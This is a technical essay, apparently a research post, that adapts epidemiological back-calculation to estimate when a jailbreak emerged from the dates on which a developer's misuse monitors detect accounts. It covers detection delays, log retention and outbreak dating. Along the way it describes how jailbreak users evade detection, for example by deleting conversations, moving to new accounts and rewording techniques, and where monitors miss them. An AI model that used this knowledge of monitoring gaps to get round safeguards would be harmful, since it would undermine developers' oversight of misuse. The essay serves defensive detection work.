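If $u$ and $q$ stay constant and each use carries an independent chance of detection, the probability that the account is still undetected after $t$ days is $e^{-ht}$, where $h = uq$, and the mean delay is $1/h$.

With 2 uses a day and $q=0.05$, the hazard is 0.1 a day and the mean delay is 10 days, because detection takes 20 uses on average. Half of such accounts are detected within a week, another quarter in the second week, and 5% are still undetected after 30 days. Proportions like these go into the convolution as $f$. The formula $e^{-ht}$ starts counting after the first use, so it leaves out the 5% of accounts that the developer would catch on that use.

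In practice $q$ is usually a product of several probabilities. Anthropic has described a real-time system in which a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. If an offline detector worked the same way, and its first stage flagged 25% of the uses of some jailbreak and its second stage caught 20% of those, $q$ would be 0.05. Doubling the sensitivity of either stage would halve the mean delay.

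A developer may not act on a single flag. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. If detection took three flags, each arriving at a rate of 0.1 a day, the mean delay would be 30 days and the developer would detect only 1.4% of accounts within five days, compared with 15% under a single-flag rule with the same mean delay. The three-flag delay follows a gamma distribution with shape 3, which brings back a quiet phase like the one before leprosy symptoms. A developer can avoid this by dating detection from the first flag and treating later ones as confirmation.

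Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of queries a day, and they deliberately set it high to avoid underestimating the risk of misuse. But when dating a jailbreak, a high value of $u$ makes the delay look shorter than it is, so the reconstructed adoptions come out too late.

### Accounts that stop before anyone notices

So far we have assumed that every account keeps using the jailbreak until the developer detects the account. In practice, some users stop earlier because they lose interest, get what they wanted, or find that the technique no longer works. (Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers to close a vulnerability within one to ten days.) Suppose undetected accounts stop at a rate of $s$ a day and are never detected after they stop.

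After $t$ days, the share of accounts that are still active and undetected is $e^{-(h+s)t}$, because both detection and stopping remove accounts from the pool. The developer detects the remaining accounts at rate $h$. Adding up the detections over all time gives the detection probability:

$$P=\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+s)t}\,dt=\frac{h}{h+s}$$

Dividing the rate of detections by $P$ gives the delay distribution among detected accounts, $(h+s)e^{-(h+s)t}$, which has a mean of $1/(h+s)$.

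If $h$ and $s$ are both 0.1 a day, the developer detects half of the accounts, and their mean delay is 5 days instead of 10. The mean is shorter even though the detector is no faster, because most of the accounts that would have taken a long time to catch stopped before the developer could catch them.

The 5-day distribution is the right one for back-calculation, because it describes the accounts whose detection dates the developer has. Using the 10-day delay would place those accounts' adoptions five days too early on average. With the 5-day distribution, the calculation recovers $P\lambda_s$, which here is half the true adoption curve.

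The delays of detected accounts cannot reveal $P$, however. All three of these cases produce exactly the same delays, with a mean of 5 days:

| Detection hazard $h$ | Stopping rate $s$ | Share of accounts detected | Mean delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 5 days |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 5 days |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 10% | 5 days |

A developer with a list of short delays might therefore have an excellent detector, or a poor one and users who quickly move on. Short delays also accompanied poor detection in the tests behind *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, where the attack methods that the detector found most easily had the longer median delays among detected streams (correlation 0.84). The researchers attribute this to selection: the detector seldom caught methods that resembled known ones, and when it did, the reason was usually an early chance alarm.

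When the developer knows both rates, it can correct for the missing accounts. Sun and colleagues describe an HIV method that weights each diagnosed person by one divided by the probability of diagnosis within the time since infection. With $h$ and $s$ at 0.1, the probability that an account that adopted the jailbreak $x$ days ago has been detected is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-0.2x})$. A detected account that adopted it five days ago therefore represents about 3.2 adopters, and one that adopted it several months ago represents 2 adopters.

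The detection probability can also be written in terms of how often people use the jailbreak in total. If an account would use it $m=u/s$ times on average before stopping, then

$$P=\frac{mq}{1+mq}$$

The chance of detection does not depend on how quickly a jailbreak is used. Twenty uses give the same chance whether they take ten days or forty, though the delays differ.

Zhao and colleagues' data give some idea of $m$. They counted 2,337 uses of "Do Anything Now" by 531 users, or 4.4 per user. The most heavily used of their seven prompts had 18.5 uses per user. At $q=0.05$, the developer would detect about 18% of the "Do Anything Now" users and 48% of the users of the other prompt. The counts date from 2023 and 2024 and come from a free service where people had no accounts to lose. Zhao and colleagues also identified users by IP address, which sometimes changed mid-conversation. Even so,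 the figures suggest that a developer with a modest $q$ would miss most casual users.

Persistent misuse is easier to detect. Anthropic assumed in a 2025 report that someone seeking serious help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. At $q=0.05$, a person who makes 60 queries has less than a 5% chance of never being flagged, compared with 77% for a person who makes five. A reconstructed adoption curve would therefore represent persistent users better than curious ones. That bias may be acceptable to a developer worried about serious harm.

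Offline analysis can still find accounts after they stop, until the developer deletes the logs, so the assumption that they vanish once they stop is too strict. More accurately, $s$ is the rate at which accounts become impossible for the developer to find.

### Frequent and occasional users

A single hazard for all accounts is unrealistic. Some people use a jailbreak many times a day and others once a week, and $q$ varies because some requests look far more suspicious than others. Many users also paste the same text, so a classifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. Repeated uses are then not independent chances of detection, and some accounts have a low hazard however active they are.

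Suppose half of the adopters are frequent users with a mean delay of 5 days, and half are occasional users with a mean delay of 50 days. Nobody stops. Within five days, the developer detects 63% of the frequent users and 9.5% of the occasional ones, so 87% of these early detections are frequent users. The rest of the calculation looks like this:

| Days since adoption | Frequent users still undetected | Occasional users still undetected | All accounts still undetected | Average detection hazard per day |
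|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.110 |
| 5 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.072 |
| 10 | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.046 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 55% | 28% | 0.021 |
| 60 | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0.020 |

The average hazard falls over time because the easy accounts leave the pool first, even though no individual account becomes harder to detect. After a month, nearly all the remaining accounts belong to occasional users. This produces a long tail. Half of all accounts are detected within nine days, but the mean delay is 27.5 days, and almost 7% are still undetected after 100 days. A developer that assumed a constant average hazard based on the nine-day median would expect fewer than one account in a thousand to last that long.

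For dating a jailbreak, the tail of the delay distribution matters more than the typical delay. A user detected today may have adopted the jailbreak last week or three months ago, and an analyst who assumes a distribution without a long tail will rule out the earlier date. The tail is also the hardest part to measure. In this example, with 30 days of stored traffic, the developer could find the first use for almost every frequent user but for only 45% of occasional users.

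Occasional users are even less visible in the data if users can stop before they are detected. If both groups stop at a rate of 0.1 a day, the developer detects 67% of the frequent users and 17% of the occasional ones, and four-fifths of the detected accounts belong to frequent users. Among detected accounts, the mean delay is 3.3 days for frequent users and 8.3 days for occasional ones. These delays differ only by a factor of 2.5, although the groups' daily detection rates differ by a factor of ten.

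Published tests of detectors show the same pattern of many early detections followed by a slow tail, though on much shorter timescales. *TERM* (2026) monitored prompts from known attack methods over 32 steps and averaged the results over 21 combinations of model and attack. Its best signal had flagged 65% of attack prompts by step 4 and 77% by step 32. If it had the same constant chance of flagging every prompt at each step, it would have flagged more than 99.9% by step 32, so a large minority of prompts must have been much harder to catch. A second signal was slower, with only 46% flagged by step 4, but it had caught almost as many as the first by step 32 (75%).

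Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, found a falling hazard when waiting time was measured as the number of attempts before a model complied. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times. One of them, Phi-3 Mini, complied with 43% of the prompts within five attempts, but with only 15% of the remaining prompts in the next five. Topol suggests that the early attempts are a critical window in which the model's safeguards weaken. A mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern even if each prompt's chance of success stayed constant across attempts. Data on detection delays could also reflect either a change over time or a mixture of cases, and the two explanations would lead to different forecasts about the accounts still undetected.

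### Where the comparison with infection fails

One person can adopt a jailbreak on many accounts, whereas a person catches HIV only once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports a ban on a network of accounts that scammers had used to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. If such a group took up a jailbreak, the adoption curve would show a single decision as a burst of new adopters. A banned user who returned on a new account would also count as a new adopter. Identity checks, which Clymer and colleagues include among their example safeguards, make this harder but do not rule it out.

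When OpenAI finds a serious offence, it may also ban the user's other accounts, so one flag can produce several detections on the same day. The Poisson likelihood treats these as independent events, so an analyst who ignores the link will be too confident in the resulting curve. It would be better to merge accounts that clearly belong to one user and keep the earliest dates.

A stolen account can have both an innocent user and a malicious one. Anthropic has seen this happen when someone used a business customer's stolen credentials. The first jailbreak attempt is still a valid adoption date, but the account's age or ordinary activity would be misleading.

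False positives do more harm to dating than to most other uses of the data. The threshold in *TERM* allowed alerts on up to 5% of harmless sequences. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a detector that caught 77% of attacks at that threshold would raise about 65 false alerts for every true one. Human review removes most such errors, but the few that remain can distort the estimated emergence date. If a developer has forty genuine detections from April and one mistaken detection from January, the analysis will place an adopter in January or earlier, and the estimate may move by months.

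The developer partly controls the trade-off between a shorter delay and fewer false alarms. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers also block requests that are only somewhat similar to dangerous ones. Widening the margin for a classifier that raises flags would increase $q$ and shorten the delay, but it would also put more innocent accounts on the list. An alert may also record a failed attempt, because the positive labels in *TERM* mark prompts from attack methods whether or not the model's answers were harmful. This matters much more if adoption means the first success than if it means the first attempt.

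Users can also try to avoid detection. People can avoid HIV tests, but doing so does not slow the disease. A jailbreak user who expects monitoring may be cautious from the start, and one who receives a warning or a suspension may become more cautious afterward. The hazard of detection can therefore fall during an account's life, for reasons that a model of constant use omits. Careful users will be over-represented among the longest delays. They may also be among the earliest adopters, because someone who devises a new technique probably knows more about safeguards than someone who copies it from a forum. The delay for the first adoption in a chain could then be much longer than is typical, and the developer would have little data for estimating it.

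Finally, the developer creates much of the delay. OpenAI has said that it treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, and that it has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. An early suspicion can then raise the chance of later flags, so the hazard depends on the account's history as well as its current use. The suspicion may also make users stop sooner, because the jailbreak works less often for them, in which case $h$ and $s$ change together.

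Diseases have this problem too, to a lesser degree. The leprosy study multiplied the yearly chance of diagnosis in Thailand by an "effort" factor, with a separate value for each of six periods. Between 1972 and 1977, when general health workers were still learning to take over leprosy care, doctors made fewer diagnoses than the standard delay would predict. The health system took years to change, but a developer can replace a detector overnight, so a delay distribution for jailbreaks needs a date and a note of which detector produced it.

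## Measuring the delay when first use is known

Doctors recorded when patients were diagnosed with AIDS, but few patients knew the day they caught HIV, so the delay between the two was hard to measure. Researchers estimated it using three groups of patients, each of which has a rough counterpart among jailbreak users.

### How researchers timed the incubation of AIDS

Hospitals record the dates of blood transfusions, so infection can be dated for people who caught HIV from one. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, found that the mean time from infection to AIDS diagnosis depended heavily on age. It was 1.97 years for children infected before age five, 8.23 years for people infected between 5 and 59, and 5.50 years for older patients.

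Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, began with 3,514 American cases of AIDS attributed to transfusions. They discarded 870 because the date of the transfusion was unknown, 157 because it was uncertain, and 93 because the diagnosis came before the transfusion. After they also removed children and a few other cases, 2,098 remained, or 60% of the original cases. Old transfusions are presumably harder to trace than recent ones, so these exclusions probably removed more long delays than short ones. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that keeping only the cases with well-established exposure dates can bias the estimate.

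The transfusion file had a more serious flaw. It included patients only after they developed AIDS, so it left out anyone infected in 1984 who was still healthy in 1990.

Studies of people with haemophilia could avoid that flaw. Many had caught HIV from clotting factor made from plasma pooled from large numbers of donors. Where clinics had kept old blood samples, researchers could test them years later and place each infection between the last sample without HIV antibodies and the first with them. The studies also included infected patients who were still healthy.

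Other researchers tested gay and bisexual men repeatedly over time. In *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS*, Lui, Darrow and Rutherford (1988) estimated a mean of 7.8 years from 84 men whose year of infection they could determine. The 90% confidence interval ran from 4.2 to 15.0 years, so even careful follow-up of a group this size left the mean uncertain by a factor of more than three.

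*Estimating the Incubation Period of AIDS* (Bacchetti, 1989) combined data from three San Francisco studies of men who were uninfected when they enrolled. Bacchetti first reconstructed the city's infection curve from each infected man's last negative and first positive tests, then looked for the delay distribution that would turn this curve into the observed AIDS diagnoses. This is the same convolution as in back-calculation, solved for the delay instead of the infections. Most of the infections had occurred between 1980 and 1982, so the spread in diagnosis dates mainly reflected variation in the delay. The estimated hazard of AIDS was close to zero for two years after infection, then rose until about the seventh year.

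When the delay is calculated by solving the convolution, any error in the infection curve affects the result. Rao and Kakehashi (2005), in *Incubation-time distribution in back-calculation applied to HIV/AIDS data in India*, obtained a mean delay of 12.9 years this way, but they had to derive their infection curve from data on how many people were living with HIV.

### Where a developer can find first-use dates

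A detected account whose first use appears in stored logs is like a transfusion patient, because the starting date is known. The delay is measured in a real user of the jailbreak being studied, so the developer does not have to assume that it is the same for different techniques. But using it to date earlier adoptions assumes that the delay was the same then. Logs usually cover only recent weeks, while the adoptions the developer wants to date may be months older, when users were perhaps more careful and the detector was different.

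The developer can also search everyone's stored traffic, including accounts it has never flagged. For each user that normal monitoring missed, it can record that detection would have taken at least the number of days between first use and the search. It should not count the search date as an ordinary detection date, because the search itself revealed these users. The resulting data resemble those from the San Francisco studies, which counted infected men whether or not they had fallen ill. For the weeks that the logs cover, the search gives the adoption curve directly, without back-calculation. The developer can then apply the delays measured in those weeks to detections of users who adopted the technique earlier. Reworded versions of the technique may still escape both the normal detector and the search.

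A developer's staff can measure the delay by using a known jailbreak on test accounts, starting on a chosen day and without telling the reviewers. Because they know the start date and the number of accounts, they can measure both how long detection takes and what share of the accounts is never caught. AIDS researchers had no equivalent method, since they could not infect volunteers to see how long the illness took to develop.

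Staff cannot reproduce how often real users would use the technique. In the hazard model $h=uq$, test accounts measure $q$, the chance that a single use leads to detection, while $u$, the rate of use, must come from real traffic. Suppose 10 of 200 test uses lead to detection. The estimate of $q$ is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9%. For real users who average two uses a day, the estimated mean delay is 10 days, but a mean anywhere from about 6 to 21 days would be consistent with the test. The 200 uses also need to differ from one another, because copies of one prompt are not independent tests and would make the interval far too narrow.

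A test run in December also measures the detector as it was in December. To learn how long detection took in March, the developer would have to run the prompts through the March version, which is possible only if it kept a copy. Recreating the human reviewers' workload in March would be harder still.

Old jailbreaks offer the most complete data. If people abandoned a technique a year ago, the developer has already detected nearly every account it ever will, so few long delays are missing from the data. But these delays were measured on a different technique, with different users and an earlier detector. The developer has probably trained its detectors on the old jailbreak since then, so they may catch a close relative much faster than the original, and a new kind of technique more slowly. The transfusion data show how much such a mismatch can matter, since applying the children's mean delay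 to adult diagnoses would have dated the infections about six years too late.

A developer with data on several old jailbreaks can at least measure how much delays vary between techniques. Charniga and colleagues suggest partially pooling data from different outbreaks with a mixed-effects model, which estimates a typical delay and the variation around it together. If the mean delays of five old jailbreaks ranged from 6 to 40 days, that range would be a better starting point for a sixth than their average. But an old jailbreak has a complete history only if someone saved the first-use dates before the logs expired.

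### Delays that have not finished yet

A list of detected accounts contains only delays that have already ended. This is right truncation, and it distorts estimates of the delay as well as the latest part of the adoption curve. If an account adopted the jailbreak ten days before the analysis, it can appear in the list only if its delay was ten days or less. The correction divides the probability of each delay by the probability that a delay would have been short enough to appear:

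$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(d_i)}{F(a_i)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the delay of account $i$, $a_i$ is the time between its adoption and the analysis, $f$ is the probability density of the delay, and $F(a_i)$ is the probability that a delay lasts at most $a_i$. The analyst chooses the distribution that maximizes $L$.

The correction changes how much evidence a single account provides about the mean delay. For example, an account might have adopted the jailbreak ten days ago and been detected five days later. Under an exponential distribution, $f(5)$ is 0.039 with a mean of 20 days and 0.015 with a mean of 60 days, so without the correction this account would favour the shorter mean by about 2.5 to 1. But the chance of detection within ten days is 39% with the shorter mean and 15% with the longer one. Dividing $f(5)$ by these probabilities gives 0.099 and 0.100, so the account provides almost no information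 about which mean is right. If it had adopted the jailbreak 90 days ago and still been detected after five days, the corrected values would favour the shorter mean by 2 to 1.

Averages have the same problem. In the table below, all accounts adopted the jailbreak on the same day, and the developer averages the delays for the accounts it has detected so far.

| Days from adoption to analysis | Observed mean if the true mean is 20 days | Share detected | Observed mean if the true mean is 60 days | Share detected |
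|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.4 | 78% | 13.8 | 39% |
| 60 | 16.9 | 95% | 25.1 | 63% |
| 90 | 19.0 | 99% | 34.2 | 78% |
| 180 | 20.0 | over 99.9% | 50.6 | 95% |

After 30 days, the observed mean delays differ by only 2.4 days, even though one true delay is three times the other. Under this model, the observed mean cannot exceed 15 days, however long the true delay is, because very long delays spread the first month's detections evenly over the month.

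The likelihood can correct for this, turning an observed mean of 11.4 days into an estimate of 20, but the developer would need a lot of accounts for a precise estimate. With 40 detected accounts and an observed mean of 11.4 days, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 11 to 80 days. With 40 accounts after 90 days and an observed mean of 19.0 days, it runs from about 15 to 31. Waiting therefore helps more than any refinement of the method, though it delays the answer by two months.

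In the transfusion data, the observation period was about as long as the delays. Roberts and Dangerfield fitted four distributions to the cases. A Weibull distribution with a mean of 8.9 years and an Erlang distribution (a type of gamma distribution) with a mean of 19.8 years matched the quarterly counts almost equally well, but the Weibull implied about 2,000 infected transfusions and the Erlang about 3,500. The counts were therefore consistent with either many infections and long delays or fewer infections and shorter delays. Roberts and Dangerfield called their results preliminary, and they doubted the lower figure because the file already contained 1,986 infected transfusions from the same period.

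Even moderate truncation can affect a practical decision. For COVID-19 in early 2020, Charniga and colleagues cite a mean incubation period of 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. The uncorrected estimate implied that covering 99% of cases would take a 10-day quarantine, while the corrected one implied 14 days. They also cite simulations in which fast epidemic growth and long delays led to underestimates of up to 50%. In the 30-day example with a true mean of 60 days, the uncorrected figure is 77% too low.

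The correction does not adjust for accounts that the developer will never detect. Suppose the developer eventually detects only a share $P$ of adopters. The probability of detection after exactly $d$ days is then $Pf(d)$, and the probability of detection by the time of the analysis is $PF(a)$. The likelihood is the first probability divided by the second, so $P$ cancels.

Estimating $P$ requires a group that includes undetected adopters, such as test accounts or the results of a full log search. The group must also be large and followed for a long time. Lui and colleagues studied 84 men, including infected men without AIDS, and their best estimate was that 99% of infected men would eventually develop it. But the 90% confidence interval ran from 38% to 100%, because a man who was still healthy might have been immune to the disease or only slow to develop it.

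### Growth and imprecise dates

When adoption is growing, most adopters are recent, so a large share of the accounts detected in any given week adopted recently and necessarily have short delays. If adoption grows at a steady rate $r$ per day, the probability that a detected account has a delay of $d$ days is proportional to $f(d)e^{-rd}$, because the group that adopted $d$ days before detection is $e^{-rd}$ times the size of the group adopting on the day of detection.

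For exponential delays with a mean of $m$ days, this gives an observed mean of $1/(1/m+r)$. If the true mean is 20 days and adoption doubles every 10 days, $r$ is 0.069 and the observed mean is 8.4 days. During a long decline, the observed mean is too long because detected accounts come mostly from the earlier period, when adoption was higher. If adoption halves every 30 days, the observed mean is 37 days. A developer that averaged delays each month might conclude that its detector was getting worse when the only change was a fall in adoption of the jailbreak.

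Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when the delay began, not by when it ended. For jailbreaks, this means grouping detected accounts by the week they adopted the technique and applying the truncation correction to each group. It then makes no difference if the next week's group is twice as large, because the likelihood compares accounts only with others that had the same time to be detected. An analyst who also corrects for growth will overestimate the delay. In the doubling example, subtracting $r$ from $1/8.4$ already recovers the true mean of 20 days, and adding a truncation correction would raise the estimate well above that.

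Interval censoring, where a date is known only to within some interval, is easier to deal with. If the first use came between $d_1$ and $d_2$ days before detection, the account contributes $F(d_2)-F(d_1)$ to the likelihood instead of $f(d)$. This matters even when the records give exact calendar dates, because a first use on 3 April and a detection on 4 April could be anywhere from a few minutes to almost two days apart. A developer can avoid the problem with time stamps accurate to the second, but needs to account for it if dates are rounded to the week.

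The formula assumes that adoption was equally likely at any moment in the interval. During rapid growth, adoption is more likely to have come late in the interval. If adoption doubles every 10 days, 59% of the adoptions in a 10-day interval fall in its second half.

The HIV studies placed each infection between a negative and a positive test, but a developer may find it hard to date an account's first use of a jailbreak this way. Under one arrangement for business customers, OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of requests. A jailbreak in the sample shows that the account had adopted the technique by that date. A sample with no jailbreaks is much weaker evidence than a negative blood test, because jailbreak users also send many ordinary requests.

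Charniga and colleagues favour a method that treats the exact event times as unknowns and corrects for truncation and interval censoring together. It works in most situations, but in simulations it estimated the mean poorly when growth was very rapid and delays were long. Those conditions would apply to a jailbreak that has just spread through a large forum and that the detector mostly misses. They also advise fitting several kinds of distribution, including mixtures, and publishing the estimates with and without the truncation correction. Mixtures suit jailbreaks because frequent and occasional users have such different delays. A developer should also apply the same cut-offs to its fitted distribution as to the data before comparing the two. Otherwise, a correct 60-day distribution will look badly wrong next to a month of detections.

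### When the logs do not reach back far enough

In the invented case of March to May, the first adopter began using the jailbreak on 20 March and was detected 40 days later, on 29 April. A 30-day record ending on that date would start on 30 March, so the developer would see an account already using the technique but not when that use began.

This is censoring rather than truncation, which would leave an unknown number of accounts off the list. The account is on the list, and the developer knows that its delay was longer than 30 days. The developer should keep the account and record the delay as "more than 30 days". If enough time has passed for all the delays to finish, the account contributes $1-F(30)$ to the likelihood.

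Suppose the developer has detected 100 accounts that used an old jailbreak, and has logs for the 30 days before each detection. If the true mean delay is 20 days, the developer will find the first use for about 78 accounts, with an average delay of 11.4 days. If the true mean is 60 days, the developer will find it for about 39, with an average of 13.8 days. These averages are the same as in the truncation example, because dropping the accounts whose first use was not found turns censoring into truncation.

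Keeping the accounts without a visible first use solves most of the problem. For exponential delays, the best estimate of the mean is the total number of days observed divided by the number of complete delays. This gives $(78\times 11.4+22\times 30)/78$, or about 20 days, in the first case and $(39\times 13.8+61\times 30)/39$, or about 61 days, in the second. Most of the information that separates the two cases comes from the number of accounts without a visible first use.

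The estimate still depends on the assumption that delays are exponential. With only 30 days of records, the analyst cannot tell whether the long delays lasted 35 days or 200, and a long tail of occasional users could make the true mean much higher than the estimate. If the jailbreak is still spreading, the truncation correction also requires an assumption about when people adopted the technique, because $a_i$ is unknown for any account whose adoption date is unknown.

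Some accounts will also appear to have first used the jailbreak during the record when they actually started earlier. An account that uses it once a week on average has a 24% chance of showing no use in the first ten days of a 30-day record, even if it adopted the technique long before. The developer would then record a delay of 20 days or less when the real delay was more than 30. The developer can reduce such errors by accepting a first use only if it follows a period without use much longer than the account's usual gap between uses, and by treating the remaining delays as censored.

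### How long developers keep the logs

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Fable 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to prompts and outputs from Anthropic's most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored their traffic. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, under which a developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic described attackers who try hundreds of slightly different wordings until one works, as an example of misuse that no single request reveals.

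After 30 days the company deletes the data automatically, unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The exception for flagged content is of limited use for dating because the first use may be in an earlier conversation that was not flagged. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which by November 2026 also listed Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, describes 30 days as a minimum and exempts data that is subject to a safety investigation. If the developer opens an investigation on the day it detects an account and preserves all of that account's traffic, it saves whatever history still exists, most of which may be lost if it waits three weeks.

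Other developers have similar limits but differ in important ways in what they store. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a 55-day limit for the Gemini API, the service through which programmers use Google's models. On its cloud platform, Google has separate rules for its own ordinary models and for advanced models from other companies, including Claude Fable and several GPT models.

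| Service | What the provider may store to detect abuse | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, covered models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts linked to suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, advanced models from other companies | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

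The longest period in the table is the least useful for measuring delays. If a provider stores only suspicious prompts, an unnoticed first use leaves no trace, and the earliest stored prompt gives the date of the first suspicion instead of the date of adoption. Storing prompts for 55 days, as the Gemini API does, instead of 30 would raise the share of first uses still on record from 45% to 67% for occasional users with a mean delay of 50 days.

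Users can shorten the record by deleting conversations. On ChatGPT Team, a plan for small organisations, each user controls whether conversations are kept, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. People who have used a jailbreak have more reason than others to delete their conversations, and those careful enough to do so probably also take longer to detect. Dates of first use would then be missing more often for accounts with long delays, and standard methods for censored data do not allow for this.

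The larger change in 2026 was in who holds the logs. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its 30-day rule but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI was already previewing an alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay stored on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but sees the content only if the customer chooses to share it.

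Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that sends its flags to the customer's staff. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, though the announcement doesn't say how long the window is. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers could still catch an account during that time, but there would be no stored conversations to search for its first use.

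The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the conversations once they are in the customer's storage. Anthropic's staff can therefore no longer search these customers' old traffic for a first use. The customer may be able to, if it has kept the data long enough and knows what to look for.

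Measuring the delay does not require the text of the conversations, however. The automated system could search the customer's stored traffic for the earliest use of the same technique, then add to the alert the date of that use and the date the stored record begins. Those dates would show whether the delay was complete or censored without revealing anything about what the user asked.

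## Estimating the emergence date from the first detections

A developer cannot take the emergence date directly from a back-calculated adoption curve, even when the delay distribution is well measured. The curve is least reliable at its start, because there are few adoptions to estimate and smoothing blurs their dates. Suppose 40 accounts adopt a jailbreak in its first week and another 40 adopt it every week after that. One pass of smoothing with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ puts 10 adoptions in the week before anyone had used it. Further passes put smaller and smaller numbers in earlier weeks. The estimated start then depends on whether the analyst sets the threshold at 0.5 adoptions a week or 0.05.

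The curve also covers only accounts that the developer eventually detects, which may not include the first adopter. The emergence date is still the date when that first account adopted the technique, if the technique spread from it to accounts that the developer later detected.

To date the start of an outbreak, epidemiologists therefore replace the assumption of smoothness with one about how the disease spread. They assume either that many people caught it from one source at about the same time, or that it passed from person to person, beginning with one person.

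### One source, many adopters

Wedding guests who eat the same contaminated dish are exposed on the same day but fall ill on different days. Investigators who know how much the incubation period varies can use the dates of illness to estimate the date of the meal. A jailbreak fits this model if somebody posts it on a busy forum and many accounts try it that day.

Suppose $n$ accounts adopt the jailbreak at the same moment, the developer eventually detects all of them, and the detection delays are independent and exponential with a mean of $m$ days. The probability that one account is still undetected after $t$ days is $e^{-t/m}$, so the probability that all $n$ are still undetected is $e^{-nt/m}$. The first detection therefore comes $m/n$ days after the start on average. With 20 accounts and a mean delay of 10 days, the first detection comes after half a day on average, and within a day and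 a half 95% of the time. If some accounts are never detected, $n$ is the number that eventually are.

The date of the first detection is thus a close estimate of when the jailbreak emerged, even though the average account goes undetected for ten days. The developer can improve this estimate slightly, without knowing $n$ or $m$, by subtracting the average gap between the first few detections. That gap is also close to $m/n$ (0.57 days for the first five in this example).

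This works less well if detection is unlikely in the first days. If the developer identifies an account only after three flags, and this takes 30 days on average, the median time to the first detection among 20 accounts is seven days, compared with one day for exponential delays with the same mean. People may also take a while to try a technique they have read about. If they first use it three days after the post on average, and detection then takes another 10 days on average, the median time from the post to the first detection among 20 accounts rises from 8 hours to 1.6 days.

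Inhalational anthrax is a good disease for testing this model because it does not pass from person to person. In *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release*, Legrand, Egan and colleagues (2009) simulated 40 secret releases of spores into the air in Great Britain, each of which made 19 to 39 people ill. They then tried to recover the time, place, height and size of each release from the dates when the first 5, 10 or 15 patients developed symptoms and the places where those patients lived and worked.

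With only five cases, the estimated time of release was within 10 hours of the truth in 33 of the 40 outbreaks. Extra cases mainly improved the estimates of location and outbreak size. The typical error in location fell from 2.0 km with five cases to 0.9 km with ten and 0.7 km with fifteen, while the typical error in size fell from 71% to 45% and then 32%. Two older methods that ignored location dated the releases about as well.

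The formula $m/n$ helps explain why so few cases are enough. The rate at which the body clears spores in the simulation implies that, at low doses, the first spore takes about nine days on average to germinate in someone who will fall ill. An average outbreak had 27 cases, so the first germination should come about eight hours after the release.

Symptoms appear a median of two days after germination, and the analyst has to subtract this delay to estimate the release time. When Legrand and colleagues deliberately assumed five days instead of two, their estimated release times shifted by an average of 71 hours, almost the full three-day error. A developer whose detector needs several flags would face the same risk, because any error in the assumed length of the quiet phase shifts the estimated emergence date by about the same amount.

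The anthrax test was also made easier by assuming that doctors reported every case and that there was only one release. The researchers warn that with several releases, a handful of cases might not be enough to estimate anything. They also found that preventive treatment based on the first five cases averted more illness than treatment that waited for ten or fifteen, even though waiting made the estimate more precise. A developer has a similar reason to estimate early, since the logs from a jailbreak's first days may be about to expire.

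### One adopter at a time

A jailbreak that spreads through private messages needs a different model. The first adopter might tell three friends that evening, or nobody for a month, and many chains of sharing end before the developer detects anyone using the jailbreak. While a chain is small, chance matters as much as the average rate of spread.

Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, dated such a chain from its first detection alone. Alpha, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, was first found in a British sample from 20 September 2020. The researchers assumed that testing found 25% of infections and that laboratories sequenced the virus from 4.2% of those, so about one infection in 95 would produce a sequenced sample. The number of infections up to and including the first sequenced one is random, with an average of 95. They calculated how long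 an outbreak starting from one person takes to reach each possible number, then added the time from infection to sampling, which they assumed to average seven days.

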